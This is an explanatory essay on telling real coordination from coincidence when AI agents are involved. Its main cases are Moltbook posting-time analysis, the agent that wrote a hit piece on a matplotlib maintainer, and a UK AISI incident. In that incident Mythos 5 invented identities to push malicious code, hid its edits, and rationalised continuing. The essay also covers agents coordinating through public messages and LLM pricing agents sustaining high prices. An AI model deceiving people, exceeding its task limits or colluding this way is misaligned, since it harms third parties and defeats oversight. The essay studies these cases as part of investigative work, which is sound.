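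The Virginia figures come from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the Heatmap figures from Masley, and the Pennsylvania figures from Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. The pollsters asked different questions, so the rows can't be compared directly. Someone who compared Heatmap's 71% in May with Pennsylvania's 61% in August would wrongly conclude that opposition had fallen.

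The posts Linvill found date from January 2026, between the two polls in each of the first two rows, so those rows can't show whether opinion began to change before or after the posts. Both Pennsylvania surveys came later, and opposition rose 12 points between them, months after those accounts had stopped posting. A delayed effect from 90 posts with almost no readers is hard to believe. Organized opposition also preceded the posts, since the 230 organizations published their letter on December 8.

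Timing doesn't rule out Chinese state media as a cause in the same way. CGTN's video appeared two months after Heatmap found voters evenly split, and opposition then rose sharply. But American news outlets were reporting on the cost of data centers in the same period, and an auction for future power supplies had reached its price cap. Higher bills, or the fear of them, could have influenced both the voters and CGTN.

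A better test would compare people who saw foreign content with similar people who did not. For example, researchers could check whether, after "Indiana Life" started posting, opposition rose faster in Indiana than in nearby states without such a page. This comparison could still mislead if the page's owner picked Indiana because people there were already angry.

### Kevin O'Leary's accusation

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, is behind Stratos, a data center complex planned for 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. County officials approved it in early May 2026 despite protests. In a Fox News interview on May 11, O'Leary said that several critics of the project had ties to the Chinese government. He named the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Utah, the political consultancy Elevate Strategies, and individuals connected with them. He also said his staff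 had studied internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah". Elsewhere, he called his evidence "irrefutable".

Even accurate internet addresses would show at most where a device had connected. They wouldn't reveal who was paying its owner.

The people he named denied it. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at Elevate, told NPR that nobody paid the firm to make content, "let alone any foreign government". Elizabeth Hutchings of Alliance for a Better Utah said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to each year of the past decade. The steady revenue is evidence against a long-running secret sponsor, but the 2024 filing doesn't cover money anyone received in 2026.

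On June 25 O'Leary wrote on social media that he had no evidence tying any of them to China. Maria Bartiromo, the Fox host who had interviewed him, apologized the next day and said the network knew of no such evidence either. A Utah state senator who had shared the claim also apologized.

In July, Alliance for a Better Utah, Finlayson and Josh Kanter, whom O'Leary had also named, sued him and Fox News for defamation. Both defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case in September. O'Leary argued that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his statements as fact, as Banta (2026) reports in *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*. Taylor Knuth, who had left Alliance for a Better Utah the month before O'Leary named him, filed a second suit on October 14. He says his job prospects suffered because he was named. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin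 O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports that Fox will fight this suit too and points to its public corrections. The court does not appear to have ruled on the dismissal requests by early December. A ruling that viewers would have taken the claims as opinion would decide who owes damages but add no evidence about Chinese money.

The local opposition did have an effect. After the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns, O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its original size.

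### What would reveal hidden payments

Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out quiet Chinese payments to influencers or other opponents of data centers, but he doubted that China needed to make any because the people speaking out were "real people with real passions". His doubt is reasonable, but sponsors do sometimes pay real people. Most of the influencers who promoted AI industry articles on X showed no sign of having been paid. The searches that found 200 fake accounts would have missed a paid activist, who has a genuine account and genuine followers. The lack of engagement with the fake accounts also doesn't show how much engagement a paid activist would get.

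Bank records, contracts, messages containing instructions, or testimony from a recipient or go-between could show such payments. People who refused an offer would also be useful witnesses. If a sponsor approaches dozens of influencers, a few will probably refuse, and they have little to lose by publishing the offer. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires many people who do political work for a foreign government to register. By June 2026 prosecutors had charged nobody in the Singham network under that law, but this is only weak evidence of innocence, because prosecutors may lack proof or have other priorities.

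Proof of payment would not show what the money changed. If an activist had posted against Stratos every week for a year before the first payment and kept posting weekly afterward, the money changed little. If the money paid for buses that brought 200 more people to a public hearing, it may have changed the outcome. An investigator could ask the officials there whether the crowd influenced their votes.

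At Aldermere, the rival's payment to the second director could have affected only one decision, so its effect is easier to investigate. A resignation letter drafted before the rival first made contact would suggest that the director was leaving anyway. If the director had agreed to stand for another term the week before the money arrived, the payment would be much harder to dismiss as a cause.

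## Tracing the actions of AI agents to their source

Suppose the platform opens its records to Aldermere's investigator, and one of the hostile accounts belongs to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent has also published a long attack on the finance director. Finding its owner would not complete the attribution, because there are still three possibilities:

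- A person wrote the attack and published it through the agent's account.
- A person told the agent to attack the finance director, and the agent wrote and published the text.
- The owner gave the agent some other task, such as getting Aldermere to pay an overdue bill, and the agent attacked the finance director as a way to do it.

If someone ordered the attack, the investigator should find out who that person works for. If nobody did, there may be no plotter, only a careless owner. Here, an agent "chose" an action if it acted without being told to, whether or not it has wishes or feelings.

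### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, agents there were claiming to be conscious, founding a religion about crustaceans and calling humanity obsolete. People may have directed or written these posts, although some observers thought no person had planned them. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were running the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and reporters found a flaw that let people post as any agent.

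Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents that people were prompting from those running on their own. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent on a schedule, every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person stepping in with instructions would break the rhythm. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation:

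coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

For example, an agent that leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours, a standard deviation of 0.7 hours and a coefficient of variation of 0.18. Another agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also averages 4 hours, but its standard deviation is 5.8 hours and its coefficient is 1.4.

Li treated regular agents, with a coefficient below 0.5, as autonomous and irregular ones, with a coefficient above 1, as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of agents in the study had posted too little to classify, so the irregular ones made up less than 10% of the total.

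An agent can post irregularly without anyone prompting it. One that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, has a coefficient of about 0.7, which puts it in the middle group. An agent that posts regularly may still be following a person's instructions. Someone could order it to criticize Aldermere every four hours and never prompt it again, and its timing would look autonomous. The regular agents on Moltbook posted a median of 11.3 times a day, about once every two hours, which is too often for one post per wake-up. Some of them may have been simple scripts on a timer.

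Li used a shutdown to check the method. The security flaw forced Moltbook offline on January 31, and when it returned on February 3, every agent needed new login credentials. (Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart.) Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that agents with an attentive person behind them had come back first, which would support treating irregular timing as a sign of human influence.

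But Li also reports that regular agents rose from 9.2% of active agents before the shutdown to 47.9% from February 3 to 6, and attributes the rise to these agents resuming before people re-engaged. If the method can explain people returning either first or last, neither result is much evidence for it.

The shutdown may also have made some agents look irregular. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from a 68-hour outage, would have a coefficient of about 1.6, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. A 44-hour outage would be enough to raise the coefficient just above 1. Agents that posted before the shutdown and resumed as soon as it ended would have such a gap in their records.

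Other clues had almost no association with irregular timing. Li looked for promotional language, phrases reporting a finished task, and exaggerated talk of being an AI, all of which might suggest that a person was involved. Their association with irregular timing was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), and the figure was the same for characteristics of the owners' accounts, such as follower counts. Li takes this to mean that each clue detects a different kind of human influence. It could equally mean that some of the clues don't detect human influence at all. Li acknowledges having no agents whose true status was known, so the study can't settle this.

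The study claimed that none of six famous themes, including the consciousness posts and the crustacean religion, started with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the six first posters had posted enough to classify. Since 15.3% of classifiable agents were classed as clearly autonomous, four chosen at random would include none of them about half the time.

People were probably behind much of what made Moltbook famous. The better, more direct evidence for this comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, whom Li cites. Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

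Timing worked better for finding coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected in the forum's first ten days. On the 877 posts where two or more of them commented, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent accounts would be very unlikely to comment this close together so often. Li thinks one person ran all four, but acknowledges evidence against this: their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts. The timing can't show whether a person decided what the four accounts would do.

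### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, offered the project a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the code was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors" and says it accused him of "gatekeeping".

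Shambaugh described his investigation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. With help from a reader, he collected the account's public activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hit piece appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

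One person could hardly have done all of that by hand. But writing the attack took only an hour or two, so a person could still have ordered it. Shambaugh later said in an interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*: "There could have been someone steering it part of the time". He also looked at when the account was busiest but learned little, because it was often replying to other people, so its activity probably followed the waking hours of American users.

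Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator and called the project a "social experiment". The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator's messages to the agent were mostly short, such as "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The operator reported telling the agent afterward only that it should "act more professional".

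The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don’t let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." OpenClaw lets agents edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared.

The table below compares the main clues with the three possible explanations, scored with pluses and minuses as in the XZ Utils table.

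| Clue | A person wrote the attack | A person ordered it | The agent chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | − | + | + |
| Long, researched posts in a typical AI style, produced very quickly | − | + | + |
| The operator denies ordering the attack | + | + | + |
| The agent apologized and attacked nobody else | − | − | + |

The activity log and the writing style are strong evidence that software wrote the attack, but they fit equally well whether or not a person ordered it. Only the apology suggests that no one did, and it is weak evidence, because a person who had ordered the attack might also have been alarmed by the reaction and ordered an apology.

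Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are reasonable personal estimates, but in discussing the last one he says Li's study found that about 54% of Moltbook's activity came from people posing as bots. Li's figure was the share of classifiable agents with irregular timing.

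Much of the operator's account remains unverified. Posting on the agent's blog proved that the operator controlled it, but not that the rest of the account is true. The agent had also published its personality file, which matches the operator's version except that the last lines are missing. This is weak confirmation because the operator could have written both. The agent commented that its operator's guidance came only after the attack, but it also said it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on. The operator also has an obvious reason to play down any involvement.

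The messages between operator and agent would settle most of this, but nobody has published them. Daniel Feenberg, a reader, commented on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that none could see everything the agent did. Each company would therefore have at most part of the record.

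Even a complete record might not fit neatly into one category. An operator who tells an agent never to stand down makes an attack more likely without ordering one. Shambaugh thinks something like this probably happened. He also argues that the exact explanation matters less than people think, because either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is a fair point about the risk to the public, but it wouldn't be enough for Aldermere's board, which has to decide whether to accuse someone of ordering an attack.

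### The invented identities in a British test

Investigators had much better evidence in July 2026, when AI agents acted against real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The institute was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks to find a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off their developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs.

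In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

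On the project's public page, this could have looked like the pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils. The accounts were covertly coordinated, since one actor was posing as several people, but no person had planned it. An investigator who assumed that a human must be operating the invented identities would have looked for someone who didn't exist.

On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team saw unusual data leaving one of the test systems, before anyone had noticed the false identities. Within minutes, staff began reading the agent's transcript, which records its instructions, its written reasoning and each action it took. They found the malicious proposal and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs using automated searches and expert readers.

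The transcripts showed which agent had taken each action and what people had told it to do. Nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It invented the identities while trying to complete the task the institute had set. The incident therefore belongs in the third category, in which an agent chooses an action in pursuit of another goal.

The institute still bears some responsibility, as its report acknowledges. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, and it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. In some runs it had also set up the task incorrectly, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted limits. The setup error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

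The transcripts also showed that agents the institute was testing separately had cooperated. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Anyone could read the messages, but outsiders would have had trouble recognizing their purpose.

Transcripts are useful only if someone keeps them and searches the right ones. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins during earlier cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

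At Aldermere, the investigator should immediately ask the agent's owner and the company that supplies its model to preserve their records. The company's records would be more reliable because the owner could have edited their own. But if the owner runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the company won't have any records, and the investigator may have only the kind of evidence Shambaugh had.

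### Why Mythos 5 continued

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the test. If it attacked because it mistook real people for simulated ones, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated websites, so that no real person was at risk.

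They started from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced the transcript up to that point with a summary, as agents routinely do on long tasks to save space, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

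With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A simple mistake about who was real therefore can't explain its behavior.

The researchers suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning tended toward whatever conclusion would let it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants have the same kind of file, so its presence doesn't favor either explanation. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion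 that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favors completing tasks is part of the cause. They call their evidence indirect because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60% of its runs. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four. The 32% is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may act differently when it believes the results are real.

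Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognize the scenarios as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from this awareness. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the incident "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organizations have a stake in how people understand the incident, and they are sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for separate review.

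The replays suggest that investigators should trust a transcript's record of actions more than the model's stated reasons. An automated monitor that accepts those reasons may miss an attack because the model described its target as simulated. Asking the agent afterward is no more reliable. If Aldermere's investigator asks the agent whether smearing the finance director would be wrong, it may well say yes, but Mythos 5 gave similar answers about attacks it went on to carry out.

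## AI systems that behave alike without an agreement

Suppose the investigator finds forty AI agents among Aldermere's hostile accounts, each with a different owner. On the same morning, all forty posted about the company's bookkeeping, and twelve called it "a house of cards". The board would reasonably suspect a script if forty people had done this, but agents could do it without any contact, because many may be copies of one model that had read the same article. The model and the article would then be a common cause of the similar posts.

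### How alike the models are

Copies of a model share everything it learned in training. Models from different companies also have a lot in common, since developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this by comparing wrong answers, because two good models will agree on the right ones anyway. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, and more accurate models did too, even across companies. This suggests that models may become more alike as they improve.

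Random choice is too low a baseline, though. If 80% of all errors on a question go to one tempting option and 10% to each of the other two, two unconnected models that both answer wrongly will match 66% of the time. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models from 20 providers five times on each question. For each pair, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often the two should match. They also compared the models' answers to open-ended requests and found little variety in meaning. For example, a model from OpenAI and one from IBM built a joke on the same peanut pun.

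Other recent studies also find that AI models make very similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, less often than the best single model (91%). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

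*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates from different models contain less information than two independent ones. If forty agents all conclude that Aldermere's books are wrong, the board should not treat their conclusions as forty independent findings.

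When firms screen applicants with AI models that behave alike, the results can also look like a blacklist. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but an applicant who saw only the twenty refusals could easily suspect that the firms had talked to each other.

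Agents do not always sound alike. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that individual posts on the AI forum Moltbook stayed quite different from one another, although the average subject matter hardly changed from day to day. Different instructions probably explain some of that variety, and the people prompting the agents may explain some too.

### What to compare the agents with

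The right null model is a set of independent runs of the same systems on the same inputs. The investigator would give each of the forty agents' models the same article and ordinary instructions many times, with no contact between runs, and count how often "a house of cards" appears. If the phrase appears in 30% of runs, twelve uses among forty agents is the expected number without coordination. If it appears in 0.1% of runs, twelve uses would almost never occur by chance.

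*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* shows why the inputs have to match. Two answers from the same model to the same question had errors that correlated at about 0.91. When the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and batch of runs, the correlation fell close to zero, as expected for independent answers. When they subtracted only the average for each question, a correlation of up to 0.65 remained, because some batches had used different versions of the instructions. An investigator who overlooked the shared instructions could have mistaken independent runs for coordinated ones.

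The baseline should include only inputs that separate owners could innocently share, such as a public article or the software's default settings. If all forty owners gave their agents the same private instruction to attack Aldermere, that instruction is evidence of a plan, and including it in the baseline would hide the coordination.

### High prices without a message

Pricing experiments show that AI systems can arrive at high prices without an agreement. Each seller can see the other's price and respond to it, as with the two gas stations. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and found that the sellers could settle at prices above the competitive level. Those programs needed long, costly training, and competitors could exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them.

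Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

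The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, either of which a shopkeeper could write in good faith. The first added a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second added a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to what a monopolist would earn.

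The agents sometimes wrote notes warning against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with one of the warnings. The next price rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Notes recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may have affected the price too. The agents also responded to each other's prices. When one cut its price by a dollar, the other cut its own by about ten cents in the next round under the first instructions and two cents under the second. The high prices therefore came partly from the agents avoiding price cuts and partly from their responding to each other's cuts. An updated version of the paper reports similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

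The effect depends heavily on which sellers are competing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar experiment, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
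| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

If two sellers use similar agents, a price 22% above the competitive level is weak evidence that their owners made a deal. The same markup among five sellers would be harder to explain without a deal, if the real market resembles the experiment.

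Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same result. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their competitor's past prices and set a new price every round. Prices moved toward competitive levels when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only at intervals. An auditor therefore needs to know what data an agent sees and how often it acts, as well as its model and instructions.

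### Shared pricing software in court

Two US appeals courts have ruled in cases against hotels that used the same pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case against hotels in Las Vegas. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. *Leaving Las Vegas* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), a law firm analysis, attributes the different outcomes to what the plaintiffs alleged. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped the claim that the hotels had an agreement with one another, and they did not allege that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

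The Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged that each hotel supplied its current private prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors did the same, and accepted about 90% of the recommended rates. They also said that rates rose while occupancy fell, which resembles the plus factors courts look for in other cartel cases. These remain allegations, and the court made no finding about how the software works.

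*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, describes a potential conflict between the two rulings. Arnold & Porter's reading seems more convincing, because the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if the software shared confidential information. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* adds that using the same tool as a competitor is not by itself an antitrust concern. An agreement becomes more plausible when each company knows that its confidential data helps set its competitors' recommended prices.

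The US Justice Department draws a similar line in its settlements with RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, and with the property companies Greystar and Cortland. According to the National Law Review, the main concern is software that uses competitors' current private data, and older data raises less concern. New York went further by banning software that advises landlords on rents, renewals, how full to keep a building, or other lease terms, Newsday reports. RealPage sued, and in September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought the company "marginally" likely to win its argument that the law restricts free speech. California has also passed a law on algorithmic price-fixing. *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot*, from the advocacy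 group Economic Liberties, says the law was meant to clarify that such collusion is illegal there.

### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon protested on Reddit and X, many with the hashtag #keep4o, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Many people had demanded the same thing at the same time, and all of them had been talking to the same AI system, which raises the question of whether the system helped bring about its own return.

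Attachment alone could explain the protest. Many users liked the model's warm manner, and they could have objected independently when they found it gone. (In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.) If attachment was the main cause, the first protesters should mostly have been heavy users, including many who had no contact with other protesters.

Users also coordinated openly by sharing a hashtag and petitions. If this coordination was the main cause, posts should have increased after calls to action, and many should have copied the same wording.

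A third possibility is that GPT-4o's replies encouraged people to protest or helped them write their complaints. If this happened in thousands of separate conversations, the protests would have had a common cause, even though the copies of the model never communicated with each other. But GPT-4o had little opportunity to do this before the first protests, because OpenAI removed it the day it released GPT-5 and most users could no longer ask it in ChatGPT what to do about its removal. Earlier conversations may have deepened users' attachment to it.

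When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, and this time they could discuss the retirement with the model beforehand. If the model's replies influence protests, they should have influenced the second protest more than the first. But an established movement also existed by then, so comparing the two protests can't isolate the effect of the replies.

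Public posts can show much of the organizing, but measuring the model's influence would require OpenAI's conversation logs, linked to public posts with the users' consent. Researchers could then compare people who asked nearly the same question and received different replies, which happens because a model's replies vary at random. This would be fairer than comparing all the users whom the model encouraged to protest with all the others. If 4% of the encouraged users protested and only 1% of the others did, the difference might exist because the first group already cared more and so raised the subject. On the public evidence, users' attachment and open organizing are enough to explain the events of August 2025, and encouragement by the model is unproven.

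### Which clues still work

AI changes the value of most of the clues that investigators use to detect covert coordination:

| Clue | With AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weaker | Agents that receive the same alert can react within seconds, at any hour |
| Wording | Weaker | Separate agents can produce the same phrase, and one operator can order hundreds of different versions |
| Account history | Weaker | An agent can maintain a believable identity for years |
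| Cost | Weaker | A long campaign no longer implies a paid team |
| Leaks | Weaker | One person can do what used to take a staff |
| Motive | Weaker | An agent may harm someone its owner has no reason to harm |
| Money | About the same | Payments to people mean what they did before |
| Records | Stronger | Transcripts can show an agent's instructions and actions |

Wording is less useful as evidence of coordination, since similar posts may be independent and one author may write dissimilar posts. Even a shared mistake is weaker evidence. If the newspaper article about Aldermere and the short seller's report contain the same arithmetical error, and it appears in no public document, both writers may have asked an AI model to analyze the company's filings and separately received the same wrong figure. The investigator can ask the leading models the same question a few hundred times and count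 how often the error appears.

An account history that began before such agents existed is harder to fake, though an operator can buy an old account. The absence of a leak is now even weaker evidence against a covert plot. Using Grimes's highest estimate of the risk, a plot of ten people had a 2.4% chance of exposure in ten years. The same formula gives 0.24% for one person running 300 agents. But agents can give themselves away in other ways. The one that attacked Scott Shambaugh published the file that defined its personality.

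Asking who benefits can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In the British test, Mythos 5 put pressure on a software maintainer although nobody at the institute wanted it to. Payments are more dependable evidence. A rival's secret payment to Aldermere's director remains just as suspicious, and bills for using an AI model may identify the customer behind a network of agents. But an operator who needs fewer helpers makes fewer payments, so finding none is weaker evidence of innocence than it used to be.

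### Tests that are impossible with people

If investigators have an AI agent's transcript, model and settings, they can restore the situation at an earlier point and let the agent continue many times to see whether it makes the same decision, as the British institute did with Mythos 5. They can't rerun a human director's decision to resign in this way. If Aldermere's agent attacks the finance director in 60 of 100 replays without an order to do so, a secret order isn't needed to explain the original attack. If it never attacks in 100 replays, the investigator should check whether an instruction is missing from the transcript.

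Investigators can also change one instruction and leave everything else the same. If deleting a line such as "never back down" stops the attacks, that line helped to cause them. Fish and colleagues used the same approach to compare two versions of their pricing instructions.

Cutting a channel between agents tests whether contact affected their behavior. Suppose the 40 agents could read one another's posts, and 30 of them called for Aldermere's chief executive to resign. If 28 still do so in a replay that hides the other agents' posts, contact explains little. If only three do, the investigator should read the hidden posts closely. Contact alone is not evidence of influence, since Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook hardly changed in response to the agents they interacted with.

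Comparing models can help locate a common cause. If several models write nearly the same post when given the same article and instructions, the similarity probably comes from the article, the instructions or training the models share. If only one model writes that post, the cause is more likely to be something specific to that model.

These tests have serious limits. Outsiders rarely have an agent's transcript or private instructions, and may not know which version of a model it used. They can run a public model on a public article, but if they guess the missing details wrong, independent agents can look coordinated or real coordination can go unnoticed. A company may also retire the model before anyone tests it. Even a complete replay may differ from the original event, because websites change and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

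Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for a replay. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it answered no, although agents based on the same family of models had kept prices high in their experiments. But a replay cannot reveal what an owner intended, since someone who knows that copies of a model will act alike could deploy them for that reason.

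Courts can give outsiders some of the access they lack. The Third Circuit did not require the Atlantic City plaintiffs to explain how the hotels' private software worked before their case could proceed. If Aldermere sued the agents' owners and its case survived the first stage, it could demand the agents' instructions and logs. To get that far, Aldermere would need evidence that made an agreement plausible, and forty similar posts would probably not be enough.
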